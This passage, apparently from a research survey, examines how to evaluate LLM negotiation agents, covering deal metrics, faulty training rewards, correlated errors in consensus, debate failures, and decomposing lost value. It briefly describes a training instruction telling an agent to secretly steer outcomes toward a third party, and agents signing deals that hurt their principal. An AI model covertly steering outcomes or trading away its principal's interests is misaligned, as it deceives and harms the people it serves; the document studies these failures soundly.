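The first term measures the buyer's gain, and the second measures how far the buyer brought the price down. The variable A measures how similar the purchased item is to the one the buyer wanted, by comparing a language model's numerical representations of their descriptions. The researchers fitted the weights to the choices of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations. MERIT predicted these choices better than profit did, scoring 0.80 against 0.68 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

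The buyer with the highest deal rate often doesn't have the highest MERIT. Among the older models in the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo closed the most deals (88.5%), but Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest average MERIT while closing 80.3%. Refusing to concede can raise a buyer's score even if it loses some deals. When the newer Gemini 3 Flash chose its own offers for a single product, it closed nearly all its deals and scored 1.87. When it had to follow a fixed schedule that raised its offer from half its budget to all of it, it closed only 76.7% but scored 2.12. Under the same schedule, however, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode closed only 10.4% of its deals, and its score fell from 1.65 to 0.28.

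MERIT contains a hidden deal bonus of its own. For example, a seller with a cost of $400 might first ask for $550, while the buyer is willing to pay at most $500. If the buyer pays exactly $500, it gains nothing but scores about 1.4, mostly from the third term, which rewards getting the right item. Oh and colleagues don't let the first term fall below zero, so a buyer that overpaid at $520 would still score about 1.3. Judging by the published averages, a failed negotiation scores 0. But the $500 already includes how much the buyer wants the item, so walking away is better than paying $520. The third term makes more sense when several products are on offer, because it can then show that the buyer settled for the wrong one.

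### Deals the agents should have refused

Weak models in Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment agreed to loss-making contracts in almost a fifth of negotiations. In a third of Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum. This error is easiest to recognise in such cases, because every possible deal is a loss for someone. Buyers almost never broke their limits in these negotiations. Sellers did so more often, at rates ranging from zero for o3 to 2.3% for GPT-4.1.

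The opponent made a large difference. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of the negotiations that should have failed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. A principal who looked only at the deal rate would count these sales as successes.

*TERMS-Bench* also includes 600 cases per model in which no price suits both sides. Qwen3.6-Plus made a deal in one of them, and the other 12 models made none. Most of these models are newer than those in the tournament, and they faced a program with fixed rules, so the better result may be due to the models, the opponent or both.

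An agent that respects a price limit can still lose money if it has other costs to cover. In a commercial version of *TERMS-Bench*, merchants also have to pay for fulfilment and overheads. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of the negotiations and lost money on 32.6% of the deals it did close. It was both too cautious and too careless, but its average profit margin of about 26% showed neither problem, because other weak agents had similar margins. The share of attainable profit that each agent missed did set it apart, at 80% for GPT-4o-mini, 50% for the best fixed rule and 29% for Claude Opus 4.6.

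### What training rewards count

A badly designed reward for deals does more damage in training than in evaluation, because the agents learn from it. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. The models then bargained with GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning strengthened behaviour that earned higher rewards.

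Imitation and reinforcement learning had opposite effects. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus per deal, but in most conditions they closed fewer deals. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, the larger model closed 97.3% of worthwhile deals before imitation and 49.3% after it. After reinforcement learning it closed 99.0%, but its share of the surplus per deal fell to 40.2%, close to the 39.4% it had before any training.

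Multiplying the deal rate by the share per deal gives the share of available surplus earned per negotiation, which shows which training stage helped. This seller earned about 38% before training and 40% at the end. In between, its share per deal was at most 68%, so it earned at most 34% per negotiation, and it gained from becoming less selective again. The opposite happened with the smaller model as a buyer. Imitation raised its deal rate from 53.5% to 69.8% and its share per deal from 22.4% to 40.8%, so it earned 28% per negotiation instead of 12%. Reinforcement learning then cut its share per deal to 20.4%, so it could have earned at most 20.4% per negotiation even if it had closed every deal.

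The reward contains no explicit bonus for agreement. It gives up to 1.5 points for valid commands and consistent offers, and up to 1 point for the trained model's share of the surplus. This last part is 0 if the negotiation fails or the model accepts a loss, so closing a deal can increase it but never reduce it, compared with walking away. The study defines the utility of a deal beyond an agent's limit as minus infinity, but the models did not learn from that definition.

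The smaller model's behaviour as a seller fits this explanation. When no worthwhile deal existed, it sold at a loss to o3-mini in 4.0% of cases before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The larger model did so in at most 0.25% of cases at every stage, so the faulty reward did not have this effect on every model. The experiment can't show why the two models differed, because it included only those two and one training opponent.

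Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for deals beyond the agent's limit, more varied opponents, and training that teaches the agent its limit first and rewards surplus later. The penalty should grow with the loss. A share of the surplus can't measure a loss when there is no surplus to share, so a designer could measure gains and losses relative to the item's usual price.

In *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a Qwen3 model discuss a dilemma with opposing instructions, for example to spend as little as possible and to buy the best. After each turn, GPT-4o-mini checks whether they have agreed on one concrete plan. If they agree within seven turns, one of them writes up the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", an ideal made up of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. The reward is this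 score, with no separate bonus for agreeing, or 0 if they don't agree in time.

Agents earn no points for agreement itself, and a bad plan can score less than a good one. But they score only if they agree, so a plan that earns 1 point is better for them than a justified refusal. One of the 50 instructions used in training tells an agent to secretly steer the outcome in favour of a third party. An honest partner may be right to refuse a deal with such an agent, but would earn nothing for refusing.

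During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the number of rounds needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. There is some evidence that the solutions improved too. GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, preferred the trained model's resolution of the conflict to the original model's in 57% or 63% of clear verdicts, depending on how the models generated their text. But GPT-5.2 compared written solutions, and nobody measured how well the plans met the two agents' objectives.

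### Giving refusal its proper value

An evaluator should include cases where no deal is right and report their deal rate separately. The opponents in these cases should be persuasive, since GPT-4.1 sold at a loss five times as often against o3 as it did on average. A deal can also have a good price but bad terms. In a small test in *From Chats to Markets*, a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but added an extreme clause, such as a right to refunds for a century. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B consistently refused.

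All these tests measure whether an agent protects its own side. They would not catch the Thin plan, because both launch agents prefer it to no deal. For agents with a common principal, the evaluator has to add cases in which a deal benefits every agent but leaves V lower than no deal would. The agents can pass such a test only if their instructions include enough information about V or specify when to ask.

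The score also needs to reflect the true value of walking away. In the commercial version of *TERMS-Bench*, a merchant that walks away receives the profit from an outside option, which varies between cases. In the launch, a training reward equal to V would give the agents 40 for a deadlock and 30 for the Thin plan. A reward that gave 0 for every deadlock would teach them to sign the Thin plan. The automated profit checks that Liang and Xu recommend before weak models sign contracts also need to compare the contract with the firm's real alternative, which may be better than a profit of zero.

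The evaluator should report the value per negotiation alongside the value per deal. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which agents run a business and bargain with suppliers, explains that surplus per deal alone would reward an agent for taking one excellent deal and abandoning the rest. The agents that earned the most per deal were the ones that sometimes held out until talks collapsed. The benchmark therefore also compares the total surplus with what a perfect buyer would get by closing every honest deal at the supplier's lowest price. It subtracts losses from bad deals instead of counting them as zero. Because this figure is pooled, large contracts count for more.

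## Consensus and satisfaction as evidence of a good plan

A deal rate measures only how often the agents reach an agreement. A consensus rate and a satisfaction rating seem more informative because they reflect how the agents and the principal, respectively, judge the result.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose the company asks three reviewing agents whether the launch needs a security test. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.2³ = 0.008. A unanimous answer is therefore right 0.512/0.520 = 98.5% of the time.

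In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved a general result of this kind for majority votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer. If voters decide independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then adding voters (keeping their number odd) makes the majority more likely to be right, with a probability that approaches 1.

If reviewers are worse than chance, their agreement is evidence against the answer they chose. When each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, a unanimous answer from three of them is right in 23% of cases. The sales and engineering agents' bargaining positions would be even less reliable as votes on this question, because both agents always prefer to leave out the test. Their agreement shows that the Even plan suits their own objectives. To get evidence about V, the company has to ask them which plan is better for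 the company and give them the facts about break-ins.

Unanimity also adds no evidence when reviewers copy each other. If two reviewers repeat whatever the first one says, all three always agree but are still right only 80% of the time. Shared errors weaken the evidence even without copying. Suppose half the time all three reviewers rely on the same document and give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time, and otherwise they judge independently. They are then unanimously right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.656 and unanimously wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104, so a unanimous answer is right 86% of the time. With ten reviewers the figure falls to 82%, because ten independent reviewers rarely all agree and unanimity usually comes from the shared document.

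A secret ballot prevents voters from copying each other, but they can still make the same errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that common evidence, concepts and working conditions make votes correlated even if no voter influences another. Language models probably share many such causes, since their training data overlap.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters. Nine models from seven families judged, separately, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

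k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges like them could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Unanimity still helped identify the easier items, since the panel's majority was right on only 72.0% of all items.

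Numerical estimates have the same problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different models correlated at 0.591, so 30 estimates gave about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. A company that averaged 30 models' estimates of the probability of a break-in might learn little more than it would from two.

### Debates that end in a wrong consensus

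Agents that discuss a question can correct each other's errors or spread them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate multiple-choice questions with ten options. The models first answered separately, then revised their answers three times after seeing summaries of each other's reasoning. On 469 of the 1,963 questions on which they initially disagreed, they ended up unanimous on a wrong answer, an outcome called *wrong-consensus convergence*.

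| Subject | All questions ending in consensus | Disputed questions ending in wrong consensus | Wrong consensus flagged by the check | Correct consensus flagged by the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 92% | 34.8% | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Psychology | 98% | 33.3% | 91.2% | 43.3% |
| Health | 98% | 31.7% | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Economics | 98% | 25.9% | 62.0% | 26.5% |
| Engineering | 94% | 24.0% | 88.0% | 41.1% |
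| Chemistry | 98% | 19.1% | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Physics | 97% | 16.0% | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 99% | 12.1% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| All | 97% | 23.9% | 81.9% | 31.9% |

The consensus rate varies by only seven percentage points between subjects, while the rate at which the agents agree on a wrong answer almost triples. A principal who saw only the consensus rate would trust the agents about as much on law as on mathematics.

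Debate followed by a majority vote was the most accurate method Wang and colleagues compared, so these figures don't show that debate does more harm than good. But agreement before the discussion was much better evidence of a correct answer than agreement reached through it. The models ended in a wrong consensus on 5% of the 2,195 questions where they agreed from the start, compared with 24% of the disputed questions. Part of this gap arises because the disputed questions were harder.

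The proposed check, shown in the last two columns, averages the probabilities that the three models state for each option and keeps every option whose average is above a threshold. Wang and colleagues set the threshold on questions with known answers, so that the right option is kept about 95% of the time. If only one option remains, the system acts on it, and if several remain, a person chooses between them. This technique, *conformal prediction*, guarantees the 95% on average, provided that new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

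Across all subjects, the models reached a consensus on 4,020 questions, and 14.6% of these answers were wrong. The check would send 39% of the 4,020 to a person, and about 4% of the remaining answers would be wrong. In law it flags almost everything, right or wrong, and leaves the reviewer with an average of 6.9 of the ten options. In mathematics it misses 31 of 35 wrong answers. A much simpler rule flags a consensus whenever the highest average probability is below 95%. This rule flags 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the correct ones, so the check's main advantages are its guarantee and its list of options.

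To use the check on joint plans, a company would need past cases in which it had worked out the best plan by other means. Even then, agents that were all confident the launch needed no security test would probably pass.

### Three rates that can move in different directions

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, report three figures for each set of debates:

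- The *consensus rate* is the share of initially disputed questions that end in unanimity. It leaves out questions on which the agents agreed from the start, so it is usually lower than a rate for all discussions.
- *Accuracy* is the share of all questions on which the final majority vote is right.
- The *consensus correctness rate* is the share of the consensuses formed after a disagreement that are right.

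The researchers changed only what the prompts said about the relations between the agents, such as how each should respond to the others' opinions and proposals. In one comparison, three open-weight models answered 1,000 questions. When the prompts made these relations fully positive instead of fully negative, the consensus rate rose from 33.8% to 76.9%, but the share of consensuses that were correct fell from 66.9% to 58.4%. For every 100 disputed questions, the models thus reached about 23 right and 11 wrong consensuses with negative relations, and about 45 right and 32 wrong with positive relations.

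Accuracy also rose between these two conditions, so friendlier agents gave better answers overall, although their agreement was less reliable. But hostile agents are a poor baseline, and agents with fully positive relations were less accurate than agents whose prompts didn't mention relations in 10 of 12 comparisons. Accuracy is the relevant measure for a principal who acts on every answer. A principal who acts only on unanimous answers and has staff decide the rest needs the other two rates, which show how often the agents' agreement is wrong and how much work is left for the staff.

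For some tasks, agreement is itself the goal. Shen and colleagues also used opinion survey questions, which have no universally right answer, and they treat the consensus rate as a suitable measure for these if the task is to reach a common position. Similarly, if the two departments in the launch need a common format for their weekly reports and any format will do, V depends almost entirely on whether they agree. The choice between the Even plan and the Tested plan is different, because the company gains or loses $30,000 depending on which one they agree on.

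Coordination can help a plan succeed, but it may not be enough on its own. In another experiment, agents played fishermen who shared a stock of fish. Positive relations usually helped them preserve the stock better than negative ones did. The researchers scored the agents mainly on how long the stock lasted and how much they overused it. This is the right choice because fishermen can also agree to catch too much.

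### Premature consensus and hidden disagreement

The transcript of a discussion can show whether the agents had good reasons to agree. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified the errors in 3,211 discussions that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. They found premature consensus in 1,913 of them (59.6%), in four forms that can occur together:

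- Agents agree because others agree, without checking the answer (1,053 discussions).
- An early answer or a dominant agent fixes the direction, and the group never gets away from it (571).
- The group stops although evidence is missing or nobody has tested the solution (367).
- The agents appear to agree, but a real conflict remains unresolved (153).

Premature consensus appeared in 20% of successful discussions, compared with 71% of failed ones on the same kinds of task. The true difference may be smaller, because the model that labelled the failed discussions was told that they had failed, while the one that labelled the successful discussions was not told the outcome.

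Larger groups were not better at preserving a correct minority view. With three agents, 11.4% of discussions had a correct minority that lost, and 7.9% had a correct minority and ended with the right answer. With seven agents, the figures were 17.7% and 2.5%. The agents' stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. It rose by 10.5 points to 89 out of 100 in discussions that ended wrongly, and by 5.5 points to 93 in those that ended correctly. On questions that required combining several facts, letting the agents retrieve documents reduced failures from 74.6% to 36.4%, whereas increasing the team from three agents to seven had no significant effect.

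A transcript can't show a disagreement that no agent expressed. To measure it, an evaluator has to record each agent's judgement before the agents see anything from the others. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) did this with 480 workplace decisions, such as whether a bank should let a suspicious transfer proceed, block it or send it for review. Four copies of a model first decided in private. They then read comments that the researchers had written in advance, which hinted at group support for a wrong option without revealing any votes. Finally, each copy gave a public decision and guessed what the group had privately decided.

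The main measure is the share of cases in which at least three of the four agents were right in private and at most one was right in public. It ranged from 9.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 47.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose individual accuracy fell from 77.0% to 29.2%. With neutral comments, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy was 72.8%, so extra text alone does not explain the fall. Its accuracy returned to 77.1% after the agents saw each other's private votes.

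The agents were also bad at guessing the others' private views. Depending on the model, 56% to 77% of the guesses were wrong, compared with 67% for picking one of the three options at random. But these false beliefs may not have changed the decisions, since Qwen-2.5-7B had the lowest rate of wrong guesses and the highest rate of group failure. Sheshanarayana and colleagues also caution that the private votes contain useful information about the right answer, so correcting false beliefs may not have caused the recovery. And because the researchers wrote the comments, the experiment measures how easily such hints sway the models, not how often real discussions hide a disagreement.

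### Project Deal: worse prices, similar ratings

A principal's satisfaction avoids some of these problems because the principal knows what it wants better than its agents do, though it may not know what else it could have got. Project Deal, a marketplace in which Claude models traded 69 employees' belongings, allows a comparison between principals' satisfaction and what else they could have got.

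Anthropic gave each volunteer $100 to spend and ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5. One of the all-Opus runs was real. It produced 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, and participants exchanged the goods. Participants saw the results of all four runs and rated them before learning which was real or how the runs differed. Of the 69 participants, 61 ranked the runs and 52 finished the survey.

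| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Deals completed per participant | 2.07 more |
| Fairness of deals, from 1 to 7, with 4 as balanced | 4.05 against 4.06 |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher, not statistically significant |
| Preferred result, among 28 people who had each model once | 17 preferred Opus, 11 preferred Haiku |

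The price differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In the real run, participants averaged 5.4 deals each, as buyer or seller. At about $2.50 per deal, a weaker agent would cost its owner roughly $14 over the week. The fairness ratings don't reflect this loss. An average near 4 can also hide unfair deals, because deals that are unfair to one party cancel out those that are unfair to the other.

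Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. There is less evidence for this than for the effect on prices. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.7 points for the difference in satisfaction, so a noticeable effect is still possible. Of 28 people, 17 (61%) preferred their Opus result. If the same share of all users had that preference, a survey would need about 170 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

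Some participants may also have had good reasons to prefer the Haiku result. The runs produced different sets of purchases and sales, and a person might pay $3 more for something they really want. Prices can't show whether an agent bought the right thing. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which would have been a mistake even at a low price.

Anthropic calls the project a pilot with self-selected participants, which limits some conclusions more than others. The company assigned the two models at random, so the volunteers' enthusiasm can't explain why Opus completed more deals. The price comparison is a little weaker because it covers only items that sold, and the model may have affected which items sold. The size of the gap could be quite different among strangers trading cars or supply contracts. Self-selection matters most for the opinions.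 46% of the participants said they would pay for such a service, but the participants were employees of the company that makes the model, had volunteered and were trading with colleagues.

The price gap also doesn't mean that the market created less value overall, because a price only sets how much money the buyer pays the seller. Whether the extra deals made the participants better off depends on how much the buyers and sellers valued the items, which can't be inferred from prices alone.

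### Checks to collect with the ratings

A low consensus rate shows that the agents' discussions are stalling, perhaps because their instructions conflict or some of them lack information. To use a high rate as evidence of good plans, a company needs an independent evaluation of at least some of those plans. It can draw agreed plans at random and have a solver or a specialist calculate V. If about 15% of the agreed plans are wrong, the company can estimate that share to within about seven percentage points from a sample of 100. The sample should include plans that the agents accepted quickly and confidently, because a review of disputed cases alone would miss errors that the agents share.

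Private votes take less work. Before the launch agents exchange any messages, the company can ask each one which plan is worth most to the company and why, and store the answers. If the agents vote for different plans and later agree, the company can look in the transcript for the fact or argument that changed a vote. If they all vote for the same plan from the start, they haven't copied each other, but they may still share an error. In that case it helps to consult someone with different information, such as the security staff, before adding another copy of the same model.

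Satisfaction ratings help find things that the principal cares about but forgot to put into V. For example, if a participant complains about getting a second snowboard, the agent's instructions should have listed what he already owned. To judge how good the terms are, the principal needs a comparison that it can't make alone. A seller who sees only that the bike sold for $38 can't know that another agent got $65 from the same buyer. A company can rerun a sample of negotiations with the same instructions but a different model on its side, then show the principal both results without saying which model produced which.

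A year after signing the Even plan, the company's managers would probably be satisfied simply because no break-in had happened. The company should therefore ask for their opinion of the plan before the outcome is known, and show them the expected values of both plans.

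## Finding where the value was lost

Suppose the launch agents sign the Thin plan, worth $30,000 to the company, when they could have signed the Tested plan, worth $100,000. The company has lost $70,000, and the normalised score is −17%, but the managers cannot tell from either figure what to change. If the agents did not know what a break-in costs, the managers would brief them. If no agent thought of a better plan, the managers would give them a planning tool. If one agent turned a better plan down, the managers would change the agents' incentives or the rule for reaching a decision.

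### Four levels between the best plan and the signed one

An evaluator can split the loss into parts by calculating V for four plans. The first, with the highest V, is the central optimum. The second is the best plan given what the agents knew, which is the plan a solver would pick to maximize V with only their combined information. The third is the best plan anyone proposed, and the fourth is the plan the agents agreed on. Making no deal counts as a proposal, since it was available throughout.

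In this version of the launch, nobody told the agents what the security test was worth, they proposed nothing better than the Sales plan, and they signed the Thin plan:

| Level | Plan | V ($ thousand) | Loss since the level above | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central optimum | Tested plan | 100 | | |
| Best plan given what the agents knew | Even plan | 70 | 30 | Missing information |
| Best plan proposed | Sales plan | 60 | 10 | Plans not found |
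| Plan agreed | Thin plan | 30 | 30 | Better offer not taken |

The losses add up to 70 because the values in between cancel: (100 − 70) + (70 − 60) + (60 − 30).

All the values in the table are true values. An agent that doesn't know about break-ins would value the Even plan at $110,000 and the Tested plan at $100,000, so a solver with only the agents' information picks the Even plan. The evaluator still enters $70,000 for that plan, because that is what the company would get.

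The engineering agent had a reason to refuse the Sales plan, because that plan gives it a utility of 2 and the Thin plan gives it 3. The refusal cost the company $30,000, including the $10,000 by which the Thin plan is worse than no deal.

A share can also be negative. If an agent had proposed the Tested plan by chance, the loss from plans not found would be 70 − 100 = −30, because the agents would have found a better plan than their information justified. The evaluator should report the −30, since replacing it with zero would stop the shares from adding up.

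To find these levels, the evaluator needs the agents' instructions and documents and a log of every offer. Even a partial split can be useful. In the GPT-5.1 teams of Wang and colleagues, for example, the solvers' proposals averaged 97 out of 100, but the teams' decisions averaged 76. So 21 of the 24 missing points were lost after the solvers had proposed a good plan, and a better solver could have added at most three.

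### Ten models and three levels of disclosure

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, measured the two lower levels for ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. *Realised performance*, W, is the normalised score of the final outcome. *Candidate quality*, Q, is usually the same score for the best proposal that would have left neither agent worse off than no trade, or zero if there was none. The *realisation gap* is

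L = Q − W,

the loss from better offers not taken. The remaining shortfall, 1 − Q, combines missing information with plans not found.

The researchers kept the markets and the rules the same and varied what the agents knew about each other. With the least information, each agent knew only its own values or costs. With coarse information, it also knew a ranking, such as which good the other agent preferred, and with full information it knew the exact figures. The prompts told the agents to maximise their own gains, and in the main runs each model dealt with copies of itself.

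In the trading game, two agents exchanged goods from stocks that both could see. Suppose agent A has two units of X and one of Y, and agent B has one of X and two of Y. A values X at 30 and Y at 70 per unit, and B values X at 80 and Y at 20. If they swap two units of X for two of Y, A gains 80 and B gains 120, for the maximum total of 200. If A gives only one X for the two Y, A gains 110 and B gains 40, and the total falls to 150. B's ranking of the goods is enough for A to see that two X for two Y is a good trade. With B's exact values, A can also calculate how far it can worsen B's terms before B would do better to refuse.

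In the auctions, three buyers each submitted one bid and three sellers each submitted one asking price, all at the same time. A program paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

| Setting | Model | W, coarse information | W, full information |
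|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade, two goods | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade, two goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trade, two goods | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trade, ten goods | GPT-5.1 | 63.8% | 80.4% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Full information helped Claude Sonnet 5 in trade by improving both proposals and outcomes, and both agents gained. GPT-6 Sol was already close to the maximum with rankings alone, so exact values could add little except bargaining power. In the markets where B had more room to gain at A's expense, GPT-6 Sol's agents made 1.50 counteroffers per negotiation that raised the proposer's gain but lowered the total, compared with 0.63 under coarse information. B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the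 maximum total, and A's fell by 22.5. Such counteroffers don't always lower the final total, since GPT-6 Luna also made more of them with full information and its total still rose.

Ten goods allow far more possible exchanges, and finding a good one is harder. In this setting, exact values raised Q for all ten models and W for nine, while GPT-6 Sol's W hardly changed.

Nearly all the loss in the auctions is in L. For Claude Opus 5.5, Q stayed above 99% while L rose from about 5 points to about 35. With full information, sellers of every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers of every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below what the item was worth to them. For example, a buyer with a value of 80 and a seller with a cost of 30 can create a surplus of 50, but if the buyer bids 50 and the seller asks for 60, they don't trade and create no surplus. Nine of the ten models did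 worse with full information, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was again the exception.

In the auctions, though, Q counts the gains from every profitable pair that the ranking of the prices produces, even if the bid is far below the asking price. A buyer who bids 5 for something worth 80 doesn't lower Q as long as the order of the bids stays the same. So a Q of 99% doesn't mean that anyone named a workable price, and L includes failures that would count as poor proposals in a conversation.

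The third setting was bargaining over the price of one item. Every agreement creates the same total surplus, so Erdogan and colleagues scored the division by the Nash product, with 1 for an even split and 0 for no deal. Full information raised Grok 4.7's Q from 0.79 to 0.97, but its W fell from 0.71 to 0.17, so L grew from 0.08 to 0.80. The agents proposed nearly even splits and then signed very uneven ones. They also reached agreement in all their negotiations, up from 80%. A company that owned both sides would gain from this change, because only the total surplus matters to it. The evaluator has to choose the objective before breaking down the gap, or they may end up explaining a loss that the principal never suffered.

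Disclosure in auctions hurt pairs of different models as well as models dealing with copies of themselves. Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with each other, and all six pairings did worse in auctions with full information, by 4.9 to 14.6 points. But all the main runs used low reasoning effort, and the confidence intervals cover differences between markets, not between repeated runs of one market. The prompts told the trading agents that equal gains and quick agreement were not objectives. A company can write different prompts for its own departments' agents, so it should test disclosure with those prompts before deciding to withhold information.

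### When an agent knows too little about its own principal

In those markets, every agent knew exactly what its own side wanted. Anthropic's Project Swap, a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, removed that advantage. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Each employee's agent then pitched books and haggled with the other agents on an open trading floor. The goal was for everyone to get a book they would enjoy.

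The agents ranked 61% of pairs of books as their participants did, which Anthropic considers surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation. Without ties, this is a ranking coefficient of 0.22, about the same as the sales agent's 0.2 in the launch. If the same rate held for the pairs of books that came up in trading, an agent that always got the book it thought better would still get the one its participant liked less 39% of the time.

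Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their participants. To separate these two sources of loss, an evaluator needs two reference allocations of the books, both scored by the participants' own preferences. One is the best allocation according to those preferences, and the other is the best according to the agents' estimates of them. The difference between the two scores is the loss from missing information, and the rest of the shortfall comes from trading.

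Suppose Ann owns a thriller and Ben owns a history book. Ann would get 8 points of enjoyment from the history book and 3 from the thriller, while Ben would get 7 from the thriller and 4 from the history book. Swapping is worth 8 + 7 = 15 points, and keeping the books is worth 3 + 4 = 7. If Ann's agent has her two scores reversed, keeping the books looks better (8 + 4 = 12, against 3 + 7 = 10), so the agents don't swap. They lose 8 points, all because of missing information. Someone reading the transcript wouldn't notice the loss, because declining the swap was sensible given the scores the agents had.

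Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions. The model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But trading accounted for the smaller part of the shortfall, so a company in the same position should probably try a longer interview before it pays for a stronger model.

So whether to give an agent missing information depends on what the information is about. Ann's agent can recognise a good swap if it learns more about Ann. But if it learns exactly how much Ben wants the thriller, it can also hold out for a better book, and the swap may fall through.

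### Changing one thing at a time

The split of the launch's $70,000 shows where the value was lost, but it doesn't predict how much each repair would recover. The table attributes $30,000 to missing information, yet telling the agents about break-ins would recover nothing by itself, because the test lowers each agent's utility by one point, however much a break-in costs the company. The table attributes only $10,000 to plans not found, but proposing the Even plan would have recovered $40,000 if the agents had signed it. They probably would have, since both prefer it to the Thin plan and the engineering agent also prefers it to the Sales plan.

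To find out how much value a repair recovers, the company has to rerun the same negotiations with only that change and compare the results. It can test for missing information by giving both agents a document that states the full objective, including the cost of break-ins, while leaving each agent's own target as it was. It can test the incentives by telling both agents to pursue the company's value without giving them any new facts.

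To find out whether one agent bargains badly, the company can replace it with a solver that maximises the same department's utility. If the company instead replaces the engineering agent with a solver that maximises V, it changes both the agent's skill and its goal, and it can't tell which change improved the plan.

Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested how delegating to separate agents affects a group's results. They built four environments with simulated users who shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. However, a single agent has everyone's requests in one place, has no user of its own to favour and doesn't need to exchange messages. Any of these could explain its advantage.

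Narrower changes make it easier to identify the cause, and the ones that worked differed between environments. A designated team leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues stopped agents from placing an order until they had read their messages. This rescued more of the failed orders than simply running them again. They needed the reruns to rule out luck, since some failed orders will succeed on a second attempt even if nothing is changed.

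Changing one thing at a time can still mislead when two causes depend on each other. Suppose the launch agents have found the Even plan, and the company considers telling them about break-ins and instructing them to pursue V:

| | Agents pursue their departments' objectives | Agents pursue V |
|---|---|---|
| Agents don't know about break-ins | Even plan, $70,000 | Even plan, $70,000 |
| Agents know about break-ins | Even plan, $70,000 | Tested plan, $100,000 |

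Whether the company provides the information or introduces the new incentives first, the first change adds nothing and the second seems to add $30,000. Two analysts who considered the changes in different orders would therefore blame different causes, even though both had calculated correctly.

A common solution is the *Shapley value*, which averages a change's contribution over every possible order. For two changes, the share of information is

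½ [(V with information only − V with neither) + (V with both − V with incentives only)].

Here this gives ½ [(70 − 70) + (100 − 70)] = 15, or $15,000, and the incentives get the other $15,000. The shares no longer depend on the order, but a reader could take them to mean that one change would bring half the benefit, when either change alone brings nothing. So the company should look at all four results before it decides what to pay for. If the runs are independent and have equal spread, it also needs twice as many runs per cell to measure the interaction between the changes as precisely as the effect of a single change, because the interaction compares four averages instead of two.

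Erdogan and colleagues found that adding a mediator reversed the effect of information. On 30 of their two-good markets, a third copy of the model, told to maximise the total gain, proposed a trade that happened only if both agents accepted. The mediator did best with exact values, coming close to the maximum, whereas agents negotiating directly reached higher totals with rankings alone than with exact values. With rankings or less information, direct negotiation beat mediation, because the agents could learn about each other as they talked.

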